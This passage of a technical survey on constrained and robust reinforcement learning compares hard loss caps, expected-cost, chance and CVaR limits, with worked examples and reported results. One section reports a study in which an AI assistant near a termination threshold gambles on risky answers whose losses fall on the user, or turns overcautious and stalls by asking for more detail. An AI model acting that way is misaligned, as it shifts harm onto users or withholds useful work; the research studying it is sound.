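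### The case against a hard bound

A hard bound can rule out everything useful the agent might do. If a slow step in the ten-step example had a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 200, no plan would satisfy a cap of 100. The designer would have to raise the cap, accept a small probability of breaking it, or leave the rare loss out of the model. Most physical activity carries a small risk of a large loss. A car can't move without some chance of a serious accident, so a cap that covered every conceivable accident would prohibit driving.

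A hard bound also gives a very unlikely loss the same weight as a likely one. Suppose the chance of a loss on a fast step is one in a billion. With a cap of 50, the agent still goes slow on every step and gives up 20 units of reward to avoid an expected loss of one millionth of a unit. An expected-cost limit of 5 would allow it to go fast on every step. The cap makes sense only if a loss of 100 would be so bad that avoiding it is worth almost any sacrifice of reward.

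A cap alone doesn't penalize harm below it, so an agent may cause harm right up to the cap for a tiny gain in reward. Adding a modest penalty on harm removes this problem.

Finally, an agent that has used up its budget can get stuck, and standing still can do harm that the budget doesn't measure. For example, a warehouse robot that stops in a doorway may block an evacuation.

### Behaviour near a termination threshold

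Agents can also behave badly if running out of resources ends the run. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent whose balance rises with gains and falls with losses. The run ends when the balance reaches zero, and any loss beyond the balance doesn't count for the agent.

In one example, an AI assistant tries to satisfy a user who will leave if total satisfaction drops to zero. The assistant has three possible answers. The last column gives the average change in total satisfaction if it is currently 10, so the assistant can't lose more than 10.

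| Answer | Change in satisfaction | Average | Average with a balance of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | always +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round left and a balance of 10, the assistant gives the very detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for the user on average. With a low balance and many rounds left, it becomes overcautious and asks for more detail, because it can earn more later only if the conversation continues. In one comparison, it switched away from the risky answer at between 100 and 200 rounds. With a large balance, it gives the moderate answer.

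Increasing the penalty for the worst outcome from 100 to 1,000 has no effect on the gamble, because the assistant still loses only its balance of 10 and the user bears the rest. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding a safe alternative instead, provided it shares no outcomes with the dangerous action. Here, the designer would have to raise the reward for asking for more detail from 1 to more than 9.

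A true hard bound prevents this gamble. If the balance must stay above zero on every path, the assistant can't risk losing 20 or 100 when it has only 10. It has to ask for more detail for 11 rounds, until its balance is above 20, before it can give a moderate answer. Blocking dangerous actions in advance removes the reckless behaviour but not the excess caution, while stopping the agent after it has run out of resources can encourage both.

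Jarne Ornia and colleagues also informally tried a similar game on five language models from 2024 and 2025. Each model started with $1 and chose between a silver coin that always paid $1 and a gold coin that won or lost $10 with equal probability. The game ended if the money ran out. With three rounds, choosing gold first gives an expected final balance of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for silver. The three reasoning models chose gold when told to think for as long as they needed and silver when told to answer quickly. The other two chose silver. With ten rounds, all five chose silver. These were single illustrative trials, so they don't measure how often models gamble.

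### A test of learned policies

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested whether current algorithms control the worst outcomes. They trained robots in Safety Gymnasium with a cost limit of 25 per episode, then ran each final policy for 100 new episodes and averaged the ten highest costs. They called a policy tail-safe if this average, which is the CVaR of the worst 10%, was at most 25.

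They began with five standard methods that limit expected cost, on three navigation tasks: PointGoal1, the harder PointGoal2, and the button-pressing task PointButton1. These are some of the results:

| Task | Method | Reward | Mean cost | Cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Primal-dual TRPO | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | Primal-dual PPO | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
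| PointGoal2 | Primal-dual SAC | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |

In all nine reported combinations of method and task, the worst 10% of episodes had costs 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Only CPO on PointGoal1 kept its mean cost within the limit despite this unsafe tail. The other eight also exceeded the limit on expected cost, so their results reflect poor optimisation at least as much as a weakness of constraining the average.

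Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger approaches:

- A network predicted whether the robot could still avoid a violation, and the robot pursued reward only where the prediction was favourable.
- The robot observed its remaining budget and paid a penalty for overspending, as in Sauté RL.
- The multiplier λ responded to the worst recent episodes instead of the mean.
- A critic predicted quantiles of future cost, and the policy paid a penalty for the highest ones.

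None of these approaches produced a tail-safe policy on PointGoal1. As the constraints tightened, reward fell towards zero, but the worst 10% of episodes still had costs above about 130. On PointButton1, the last two approaches again earned near-zero reward, with costs between 200 and 420 in the worst 10% of episodes. Each of the 38 training runs used only one random seed. The budget approach had just four runs, all on PointGoal1, which is too few to show that it can't work.

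Robots that had to run within a speed limit did much better. The table compares OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted from ORAC, with a standard primal-dual method on four running and four navigation tasks.

| Task | OQ-SAC reward | OQ-SAC worst 10% | Primal-dual SAC reward | Primal-dual SAC worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
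| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three running tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. It stayed tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper when either its optimistic exploration or its focus on the tail was removed. Lowering primal-dual SAC's limit on mean cost from 25 to 10 or 5 also gave tail-safe policies on these two tasks, although with only one seed each. The CVaR method WCSAC was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Ant, but its reward on Ant was −683.

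Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can control the tail without losing reward when safe, rewarding episodes are common. All of OQ-SAC's test episodes on HalfCheetah and nearly all on Walker2d were within the limit, with high rewards, compared with only 7% on PointButton1. This explanation is partly circular, since a tail-safe policy must keep at least 90% of its episodes within the limit. A more direct reason may be that a running robot can avoid cost by slowing down a little, while a navigating robot has to find a safe route through a different layout each time.

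In PointGoal1, OQ-SAC's reward generally fell and the cost of its worst 10% of episodes rose as the number of hazards increased. With one hazard, the reward was 27.9 and the worst-10% cost was 41. With eight, they were 26.8 and 177, and with sixteen, they were 6.8 and 397. The reward didn't fall steadily, because with two hazards the robot earned nothing. That version kept 94% of episodes within the limit, yet its worst-10% cost was 116. Even with one hazard, OQ-SAC was not tail-safe. Each version had only one training run.

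These failures suggest that the policies learned poorly, not that the navigation tasks are infeasible. The hazards in PointGoal1 don't move, so a robot that stayed in a safe starting position would incur no cost. Policies that earn almost no reward and still have episodes with very high cost are worse than standing still.

The study also didn't test an enforced hard bound. In the budget approach, the robot could still take any action after exceeding its budget, and the only deterrent was a learned response to the penalty. Zhao and colleagues enforced a limit in navigation tasks from the older Safety Gym benchmark. Their method checks each proposed movement in a simulator and replaces it if it would lead to a collision. It had no violations and earned about 95% as much reward as leading safe-learning methods. Their proof assumes an accurate simulator, predictable motion and a robot that can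 always brake and turn as required. The tasks and measures differ from those of Tetteh and Fleming, but the result suggests that robots can be safe and useful if they have the extra knowledge a simulator provides.

### Which approach guarantees more

For a single run, a hard bound gives a stronger guarantee than an expected-cost penalty if the designer knows the largest loss each action can cause, the agent always has a safe action, and some mechanism blocks unsafe actions regardless of their reward. A penalty for breaking the limit can give the same guarantee if the designer also knows the minimum probability of a violation and training finds the optimal policy. With neural networks, neither condition is easy to verify.

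A limit on the mean loss can control the total over many independent runs better than a cap on each run. Over a thousand runs, a cap of 100 per run allows a total loss of 100,000, while a limit of 5 on the mean keeps the expected total at or below 5,000. If the agent takes five fast steps on every run, the standard deviation of the total is about 700, so a total near 100,000 is practically impossible. The advantage disappears if the losses tend to happen together, or if they are so rare that the designer can't estimate the mean.

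When every useful action has some chance of exceeding the cap, a hard bound leaves the agent with no option but to do nothing, and even that may not be safe. In that case, a chance constraint or a CVaR limit gives a weaker guarantee that the agent can meet while doing its task.

The designer can also limit both the mean loss and the maximum loss, sometimes without lowering the average reward. In the ten-step example with a limit of 5 on the mean loss, the plan with exactly five fast steps earns 20 but can lose 500. If the agent instead stops going fast after its first loss, and makes up for this by occasionally taking a sixth fast step on runs without a loss, it still earns 20 on average and never loses more than 100.

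## When the assumed probabilities are wrong

A model can list every possible outcome and still misjudge how likely each one is. This error does not affect a hard bound, which depends only on which outcomes are possible. But it can cause limits on expected loss, the probability of a large loss, and CVaR to fail, and the error in CVaR can be the largest of the three.

### How far each guarantee can slip

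Total variation distance, a common measure of this error, is the largest gap, over all events, between the model's probability and the true one. Suppose this distance is at most ε for a policy's distribution over whole paths, and the policy's loss C is always between 0 and B.

| Limit | What the model promises | What holds in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | E[C] ≤ d + εB |
| Chance | P(C > d) ≤ δ | P(C > d) ≤ δ + ε |
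| CVaR | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d + εB/α |
| Hard bound | C ≤ d on every path | C ≤ d on every path |

The result for the chance of exceeding d follows from the definition, because exceeding d is an event. The mean loss is the area under the curve P(C > t) from t = 0 to B. Each point on the curve is off by at most ε, so the area is off by at most εB.

The CVaR result follows from writing CVaR as the minimum over y of y + E[(C − y)⁺]/α. With y fixed at the value that minimises this expression under the model, the excess (C − y)⁺ lies between 0 and B, so its modelled and true means differ by at most εB, and the modelled and true values of the expression differ by at most εB/α. The true CVaR can't be higher than the expression's true value at this y, so it exceeds the modelled CVaR by at most εB/α.

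These bounds can't be improved without knowing more about the error. Suppose the model predicts that a policy loses 1,000 on one path in a million and nothing on the rest, but the true chance of that loss is 1%. The mean loss is then 10 instead of 0.001, and the probability of a loss is one percentage point higher than predicted. CVaR over the worst 5% is 200 instead of 0.02, while the worst loss is still 1,000.

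A designer who knows ε can lower each limit in advance by the amount the true value might exceed it. With ε = 1%, B = 1,000 and α = 5%, that amount is 10 for the mean and 200 for CVaR. If the CVaR limit is 100, lowering it by 200 gives −100, which no policy can satisfy.

Small errors at each step add up over a path. If the chance of a loss is off by 4 percentage points on each of ten steps, ε can be as large as about 34%. The value of ε also has to apply to the policy the agent finally uses, because an agent that trains on a faulty model tends to favour actions whose danger the model underestimates. An error measured under another policy may therefore be too small.

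### The ten-step example with a 5% chance of loss

Suppose the designer of the ten-step agent assumes a 1% chance of losing 100 on each fast step, but the true chance is 5%.

| Plan | Measure | Assumed | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast throughout | mean loss | 10 | 50 |
| Fast throughout | chance of any loss | 9.6% | 40% |
| Fast throughout | chance of losing more than 100 | 0.4% | 8.6% |
| Five fast steps | mean loss | 5 | 25 |
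| Two fast steps | CVaR, worst 5% | 40 | 105 |
| Fast until the first loss | worst loss | 100 | 100 |
| Fast until the first loss | chance of losing 100 | 9.6% | 40% |

The plan with five fast steps was meant to keep the mean loss at 5, but its mean loss is five times that. The plan with two fast steps was meant to keep CVaR below 50, but its CVaR is more than 100.

The capped plan, which goes slow after its first loss, still never loses more than 100. But it now reaches that cap on 40% of paths. Its average reward falls from 29.1 to 26.1, and its average loss rises from 9.6 to 40.1. If reward and loss are both money, the plan loses a net 14 on average, so it is worse than going slow throughout, which would gain 10.

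A penalty can also lead to the wrong choice. Under the assumed probability, a fast step is worth 3 − λ, but its true value is 3 − 5λ. A slow step is worth 1. For λ between 0.4 and 2, the agent goes fast, although it would go slow if it knew the true probability. For λ above 2, it goes slow under either probability.

The general bounds are very loose here. The total variation distance for the all-fast plan is about 31%, so the bound allows the mean loss to rise by up to 306, but it rises by only 40. The bound covers the case where all the misplaced probability falls on the path that loses 1,000, but nearly all of it falls on paths that lose 100 or 200. For CVaR over the worst 5%, the bound allows a rise of about 6,100, which is more than the plan can lose.

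### CVaR as a worst case over probabilities

The dual form of CVaR defines it through alternative probabilities instead of a threshold:

CVaR_α(C) = max E_Q[C], over all distributions Q with Q(path) ≤ P(path)/α for every path.

Here P is the model's distribution. CVaR is thus the largest expected loss under any distribution Q that raises no outcome's probability by more than a factor of 1/α. The expected loss is largest when Q multiplies the probabilities of the worst fraction α of outcomes by 1/α. Those probabilities then add up to 1, so all other outcomes have probability 0.

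For the plan with two fast steps, the model gives a 1.98% chance of one loss and a 0.01% chance of two. At α = 5%, Q may make each of these outcomes 20 times as likely, which raises the chances to 39.6% and 0.2%. The mean loss under Q is then 39.6 + 0.4 = 40, which is the plan's CVaR.

A CVaR limit therefore also limits expected cost, even if the assumed probabilities are wrong by a limited factor. If no path is more than 20 times as likely as the model predicts, the true mean loss of this plan is at most 40. If the true chance of a loss is 5%, the path with two losses is 25 times as likely as predicted, so the guarantee doesn't quite apply, but the true mean is only 10. The true CVaR is 105, so the limit protects the mean much better than it protects CVaR itself.

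To make a limit on CVaR over the worst α hold despite a k-fold error in the assumed probabilities, the designer can apply it to CVaR over the worst α/k under the model. For a 25-fold error and α = 5%, this is the worst 0.2%. At that level, the two-fast-step plan has a CVaR of 105 under the model, which equals its true CVaR over the worst 5%.

The next table shows what happens to this plan's CVaR as α shrinks.

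| Worst fraction α | CVaR if the loss chance is 1% | CVaR if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 10 |
| 5% | 40 | 105 |
| 1% | 101 | 125 |
| 0.1% | 110 | 200 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 200 |

As α approaches zero, Q may multiply probabilities by any factor, but a path with zero probability still has zero probability. The largest expected loss therefore approaches the largest loss in the model's support, so the hard bound is the limit of CVaR constraints as α approaches zero.

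The error bound εB/α grows without limit as α shrinks, even though a hard bound has no error. The table shows how both can be true, since its columns differ by 90 at α = 0.1% but agree at 0.01%, where α is no larger than the probability of the worst path under either assumption. A designer who chooses a tiny α to approximate a hard bound may rely on the probabilities of very rare paths, which are the hardest to estimate.

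### Learning which transitions are possible

Castellano and colleagues call an estimated transition table, or kernel, consistent if it gives a positive probability to exactly the same transitions as the true one. A transition with damage counts separately from the same transition without damage. By their lemma, the minimal-budget calculation gives the same answer for any consistent kernel, so estimating 30% for a transition that happens 1% of the time doesn't change the calculated budget.

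To build such a kernel, the designer tries every action N times in every state and records what happens. Trials never show an impossible transition, so the only possible mistake is to miss a real one. If every possible transition has a probability of at least μ, the chance of missing a particular one in N trials is at most (1 − μ)ᴺ, which is less than e^(−μN). With S states and A actions there are at most 2S²A kinds of transition. By the union bound, the chance of missing any of them is at most η if

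N ≥ (1/μ) ln(2S²A/η).

With 10 states, two actions, μ = 1% and η = 5%, this requires about 900 trials of each action in each state, or 18,000 in total. If the rarest transition has a probability of 0.1%, it requires ten times as many trials. The number of states affects N much less, because it appears inside the logarithm. With 1,000 states instead of 10, N only doubles, although there are a hundred times as many state-action pairs to try.

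Castellano and colleagues compare this with the number of samples needed to learn a policy whose reward is within e of the best, which is proportional to 1/((1 − γ)³e²). Halving e quadruples that number, and at γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ)³ is a million. The safe-budget calculation involves neither γ nor e. The comparison slightly favors safe budgets, because they only rule out actions. The agent still has to estimate probabilities to choose well among the remaining ones, as the capped plan with a 5% loss chance shows.

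Including an impossible transition in the kernel can only raise the required budgets, which makes the agent too cautious, while missing a real one can lower them and make the agent unsafe. A designer who suspects that a transition is possible can therefore add it by hand without having seen it. The method needs a simulator or a test rig, since someone has to try the damaging actions.

### Sampling error in tail estimates

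Estimating CVaR from sampled paths takes more data than estimating the mean. For a fixed threshold y and n paths, the standard error of the CVaR estimate is the standard deviation of the excess (C − y)⁺ divided by α√n.

For the plan with two fast steps and a 1% loss chance, the best y is 0, so the excess equals the loss, which has a standard deviation of about 14. With 1,000 paths, the standard error is 0.44 for the mean of 2 and 8.9 for the CVaR of 40. Both errors are 22% of the true value, but the CVaR error is 20 times as large in absolute terms. A standard error of 1 requires about 200 paths for the mean and 79,000 for CVaR.

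The all-fast plan's CVaR is easier to estimate. It is 109, and an estimate from a thousand paths has a standard error of about 4.3. Most of the worst 5% of paths lose exactly 100, so only the few with two or more losses add noise to the estimate.

More generally, when y is the value at risk, the excess is above zero on at most a fraction α of paths, so the standard error is at most B/√(αn). With B = 1,000, α = 5% and n = 1,000 paths, this bound is about 141. The standard error of the mean is at most B/(2√n), or about 16 for the same B and n.

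CVaR estimates also tend to be too low, because the algorithm chooses y to minimise the formula on the sample, and the sample minimum is, on average, no higher than the true minimum.

The largest loss in a sample of paths is an even less reliable estimate of the worst path's loss. A thousand runs of the two-fast-step plan have only a 9.5% chance of including one with two losses, so the largest observed loss will usually be 100. But those runs contain 2,000 fast steps, and at least one of them almost certainly causes a loss. A budget calculation that includes a possible loss of 100 on each fast step adds the two and gives a worst-case loss of 200, even if no run has ever lost that much.

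### Robust constrained Markov decision processes

Instead of trusting one set of probabilities, a designer can require a policy to satisfy its limit under every plausible set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines an uncertainty set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. A robust constrained Markov decision process applies this to both reward and cost:

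maximise min J_R(π, P) subject to max J_C(π, P) ≤ d,

where the minimum and maximum are over all models P in the uncertainty set.

In the ten-step example, suppose the loss chance is somewhere between 1% and 5%, and the limit on mean loss is 5. In the worst case, each fast step adds 5 to the mean loss, so the agent may take only one. It earns 12, compared with 20 if the designer trusts the 1% estimate. If 1% was right, the agent's mean loss is only 1, and it has given up 8 units of reward unnecessarily.

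The usual uncertainty set contains every distribution within a distance ρ of a nominal model, such as a simulator. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) consider total variation, chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler distance in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*. The chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler formulas divide by the nominal probability, so sets based on them exclude outcomes to which the nominal model assigns zero probability. A total variation set can include such outcomes if they are among the model's states.

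Researchers also usually assume that the set is rectangular, meaning that the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others. The agent can then work backwards and assume the worst at each step. Without an assumption like this, even evaluating a policy's worst case is NP-hard in general. The assumption can be pessimistic, since it allows every state and action to have its worst probabilities at the same time.

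### Why strong duality fails

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example in which no multiplier leads to the right answer. The example is like a robot that earns a reward of 1 for each step at work but must also visit an inspection point. At work, the robot can stay or try to leave, and it succeeds in leaving with a probability between 25% and 75%. It returns to work after each visit.

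The worst case for reward is 75%, because the robot then spends the most time away from work. The worst case for the inspection requirement is 25%. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the expected discounted number of visits must be at least 0.1. The best memoryless policy tries to leave 42% of the time and has a worst-case reward of 1.727. The dual problem gives 1.755, so there is a duality gap. (The paper's own figures use a requirement of 1, which no policy can meet.)

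The robot can close the gap by tossing a weighted coin before each run to decide whether it will always try to leave or never try. If it always tries on 45% of runs and never does on the other 55%, it meets the requirement with a worst-case reward of 1.755. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the coin toss would gain nothing, because some memoryless policy has the same action frequencies as any such mixture. With an uncertainty set, a single memoryless policy would have to match the mixture's frequencies under every model, and in general none can.

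This also explains how one earlier method could keep strong duality. Ma and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues proved strong duality in 2024 for a different class of policies. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes that class as an ensemble of all the policies learned so far.

Duality can fail even when the model is exactly right, if the limit applies to the largest single cost. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent can stop, which earns 4 at no cost, or continue, which earns 8 at a cost of 0.5. With γ = 0.9 and a limit of 0.4 on the expected largest cost, the best memoryless policy stops with probability 20% at each step and earns 25.7, whereas the dual value is 64.8.

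Memory closes the gap here too. An agent that remembers its largest cost so far can continue on the first step with probability 80% and, if it does, continue forever, because repeating a cost of 0.5 doesn't raise the maximum. It earns 64.8. But the limit of 0.4 applies only to the average, so the agent's largest cost can exceed it, reaching 0.5 on 80% of runs.

### Memory and misjudged probabilities

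Ganguly and Ghosh prove that memoryless policies can be suboptimal under a robust limit on expected cost, even with a rectangular uncertainty set. In their example, chance first gives the agent one unit of either reward or utility, a second quantity that must total at least 1 on average. The agent then chooses which of the two to collect next. In the model, each first outcome has a 50% probability, but the true probabilities could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

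An agent that remembers the first outcome chooses the other one, so it collects exactly one unit of reward and one unit of utility on every path. A memoryless agent must allow for the chance that the first outcome is utility being as low as 40%, so it must choose utility 60% of the time. Its worst-case expected reward is 0.8, compared with 1 for the agent with memory. Memory lets the agent meet the requirement on every path instead of on average, so the probabilities no longer matter.

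Ganguly and Ghosh therefore add the remaining budget to the state and solve a linear program at each step. Their method, RCVI, needs a number of samples proportional to SAH⁵/e², where H is the length of an episode and e is the permitted error in both reward and constraint. They describe this as the first such guarantee for robust constrained problems that does not assume a separate procedure for finding the best policy. The number of samples grows faster with episode length than with the accuracy required, and H⁵ is already 100,000 for a ten-step episode.

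### Algorithms without a multiplier

Most recent methods avoid the Lagrangian. Kitamura and colleagues proposed one in 2025 that runs a binary search over targets for the worst-case objective, checking whether some policy can reach each target within the limits. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) points out that this search needs very many samples and can fail when the estimates are noisy, and develops an alternative for limits on long-run average cost.

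Ganguly and colleagues' method, RNPG, replaces the search with a single quantity to minimise, the larger of two numbers. The first is the worst-case objective, written as a cost and divided by a large constant. The second is the worst-case violation of any limit. While a policy clearly breaks a limit, the violation is the larger number, so training reduces it. Once the policy is within its limits, training improves the objective.

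If the best policy stays below its limits by a known amount, RNPG needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/e² to find a permitted policy within e of the optimum. Without that knowledge, the number of rounds grows as 1/e⁴ and the policy may exceed a limit by up to e. On four small test problems, RNPG took 49 to 177 seconds and was roughly two to six times as fast as the binary-search method.

RRPO, a method by Ma and colleagues, alternates between improving reward and satisfying the constraints. It improves a constraint whenever one is violated, improves reward when reward has fallen below the best permitted level so far, and otherwise saves the policy and raises that level. More training reduces the error in reward and the constraint violation, but only to a floor that grows with the size of the uncertainty set, so the method is least accurate when the designer is least sure of the model.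 The theorem in the paper's first version omitted this floor, and Ma and colleagues corrected it after a discussion during review.

Some small problems can be solved exactly. Varagapriya (2025), in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, reformulates the problem as a cone program, a type of optimisation problem, and applies it to deciding when to replace a machine. Cone programs are normally easy to solve, but this one contains products of unknowns, which make it non-convex. It also covers only memoryless policies, which Varagapriya acknowledges can be worse than the best policy.

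All these methods limit a worst-case average, so a single run can still lose far more than the limit.

### Limits built from data

The uncertainty set can come directly from sampled transitions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses such sets to build a shield, which blocks unsafe actions to keep the probability of a violation within a limit.

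Suppose a designer of the ten-step agent wants at most a 5% chance of any loss, and 10,000 test steps have produced 100 losses. At the estimated loss chance of 1% per step, five fast steps have a 4.9% chance of a loss, which is within the limit. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%, and at the upper end five fast steps have a 5.9% chance of a loss, so only four stay within the limit. With 10 losses in 1,000 test steps, the estimate is still 1%, but the interval extends to 1.8%, which allows only two fast steps.

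The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues does this for whole sequences of decisions. It tracks the probability of a violation that the agent is still allowed and divides this allowance among the possible next states. It permits an action only if the average allowance the action requires, under the worst probabilities in the set, is no larger than the current allowance. They prove that the shield allows every policy that is safe for the whole set and blocks all others. The guarantee holds during and after learning, at the confidence level with which the set contains the true probabilities. In their experiments, agents using shields built from single estimates could violate the safety limit.

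### Results under altered conditions

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained a simulated cart to balance a pole while keeping its largest single cost below a limit. They varied gravity at random, slightly during training and four times as much in the test. The policy from their robust method had a largest cost of zero in the test, while a primal-dual policy trained with fixed gravity broke the limit. A policy trained with their objective but fixed gravity also stayed within the limit, so the training objective may have mattered more than the varied gravity.

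Results from larger tests are less encouraging. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 robust algorithms with six standard ones under 220 kinds of disturbance. On a normalised scale, the robust algorithms scored an average of 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest disturbances, but only 5.1 points higher under the strongest. Both groups got worse as the disturbances grew. Algorithms did not reliably do best under the kind of disturbance they were meant to handle.

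Good performance was little evidence of safety in a simulated task where a robot arm had to open a drawer without exceeding a cost budget for its joint limits. Training with randomly varied physics gave a performance score of about 99.6%, but no episode stayed within the budget. SPiDR, which adds a penalty where its models disagree about what will happen next, scored the same but stayed within the budget in 84% of episodes.

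### Sensitivity to starting states

A designer who knows every transition probability exactly can still be wrong about where runs begin. In an ordinary Markov decision process, this error doesn't change the best policy, because one policy is best from every starting state. Tercan and Ozay (2025) stress in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that such a policy is no longer guaranteed to exist when there is a limit on expected cost.

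Suppose half of all runs start in a safe place and half in a dangerous one, where a single action earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 10. Under a limit of 5 on mean cost, the agent may take that action in every dangerous run. If 80% of runs start in the dangerous place, the same policy has a mean cost of 8. To meet the limit, the agent may take the action in only 62.5% of dangerous runs. A hard bound of 10 on each run's cost holds for any mix of these starting places.

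Tercan and Ozay derive three upper bounds on the best reward for a new starting distribution, which help a designer decide whether to solve the problem again. The bound that was tightest in their tests reuses the solution of the dual problem. The starting distribution appears only in the dual objective, not in the constraints, so the old solution still satisfies the constraints and gives an upper bound for any new distribution.

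In the example, a designer who solves the problem assuming that 80% of runs start in the dangerous place gets a multiplier of 0.1 and an upper bound of 0.5 on average reward. The bound is exact when at least half of runs start there and too high when fewer do. A second bound, from perturbation analysis of linear programs, is looser but also limits how far the best reward can fall. A third bound was the loosest and requires a separate solution for every starting state.

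A policy can also meet the limit for every starting distribution by meeting it from each starting state. In the example, the agent would take the profitable action half the time when it starts in the dangerous place, for a mean cost of 5 there. If half the starts are dangerous, this cuts its average reward from 0.5 to 0.25.

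## When the worst outcome is missing from the model

A hard limit on losses holds whatever the probabilities are, but only for outcomes that the model includes. If a loss turns out larger than the designer thought possible, the agent can exceed the limit even while following its rule perfectly.

### Losses larger than assumed

In the ten-step example with a cap of 100, the agent goes fast until its first loss and slow afterwards. If a loss is really 300, still with a 1% chance on each fast step, the agent breaks the cap at its first loss, which happens on 9.6% of paths. The plans chosen under the other limits also exceed them by a factor of three. The plan with five fast steps has a mean loss of 15 instead of 5, and the plan with two fast steps has a CVaR of 120 instead of 40. Slowing down after the first loss still keeps the worst path's loss to 300, while an agent that went fast throughout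 could lose 3,000.

A rare loss missing from the model affects some limits much more than others. Suppose the designer is right about the losses of 100 but has overlooked a one in 100,000 chance of losing 10,000 on each fast step. The mean loss of the five-step plan rises only from 5 to 5.5, and the CVaR of the two-step plan rises only from 40 to 44. The capped plan can now lose 100 times its cap, but does so on only about one path in 10,000.

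The same thing happens to an investor with a 20% drawdown limit who believes that an asset can fall by at most 10% in one step. At a peak of 100, the investor may hold 200 of the asset. If it falls by 15%, the investor loses 30 and wealth drops to 70, below the floor of 80. The cushion is then negative, so no risky position passes Hsieh's test. The investor has to stay in the safe asset, where only interest can bring wealth back above the floor. With a position of 133, the same fall would have left the investor with about 80.

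### A hard bound as a chance constraint

Suppose an agent's rule keeps the total loss C within d as long as every step's outcome belongs to an assumed set. The loss can then exceed d only if some outcome falls outside the set. If the chance of that is at most ε on each step, whatever has happened before, then over N steps

P(C > d) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

A hard bound is therefore a chance constraint whose tolerance δ is the probability that the actual outcome falls outside the assumed set at some step. If the probability at each step is ε = 0.01%, δ is 0.1% over ten steps, 2.5% over 252 steps and 63% over 10,000 steps. The designer of an ordinary chance constraint chooses δ and can test it, but with a hard bound, δ depends on how the designer chose the set, and often nobody has estimated it.

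The chance that a future loss will be worse than any in the model is sometimes easy to estimate roughly. Hsieh's support consisted of the returns on 2,910 past trading days. For a single fund, if the order of the days carries no information, each of those days and each of the next 252 is equally likely to be the worst. The chance that the worst day is still to come is then 252/3,162, or about 8%. A new worst day breaks the drawdown limit only if the investor holds close to the largest permitted position at the time, so the chance of a breach is lower than 8%. But volatile days cluster, so a sample from a calm period can easily understate the danger.

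Like any chance constraint, this one does not limit the size of the violations it permits.

### The price of a wider set

The obvious remedy is to assume a worse worst case, which makes breaches less likely but restricts the agent more. The table shows this trade-off for an investor at a peak of 100, with a 20% drawdown limit and an asset that gains 2% a step on average.

| Assumed worst fall | Largest position | Average gain in one step | Wealth after a 15% fall |
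|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 4.0 | 70 |
| 15% | 133 | 2.7 | 80 |
| 25% | 80 | 1.6 | 88 |
| 50% | 40 | 0.8 | 94 |
| 100% | 20 | 0.4 | 97 |

An investor who buys an asset without borrowing can't lose more than its whole value, so assuming a 100% fall covers the worst case. Losses on a short position have no limit, because the price can rise indefinitely. An investor with a maximum-loss constraint therefore can't sell short without assuming a largest possible rise.

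The investor can reduce the position gradually, but the ten-step agent can only go fast or slow. Once the designer includes a possible loss of 300 in the model, a cap of 100 rules out every fast step and the reward drops to 10.

### Portfolio insurance and gap risk

Finance researchers have studied this problem most closely in constant proportion portfolio insurance (CPPI), which applies the cushion rule to a floor that doesn't depend on the peak. *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance in presence of Jumps in Asset Prices* (Cont and Tankov, 2007) describes the usual version. The fund promises to pay back a fixed sum on a certain date, and its floor is the current price of a bond that pays that sum on that date. The fund keeps m times its cushion in the risky asset, with m above 1, and the rest in the bond. If its value reaches the floor, it moves entirely into the bond.

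As with a drawdown floor, the fund never breaks its floor if prices move continuously and it trades continuously. In the standard model with constant volatility, its cushion grows like an asset with m times the risky asset's excess return and volatility. Cont and Tankov point out a paradox in this model: a manager can raise the expected return without limit by choosing a larger m, with no risk to the floor. The investor still bears other risks. Suppose the risky asset returns 6% a year more than the bond, with a volatility of 20%. With m = 10, the average cushion grows about 20-fold relative to the bond over five years, but the median cushion shrinks to less than a thousandth of its initial size.

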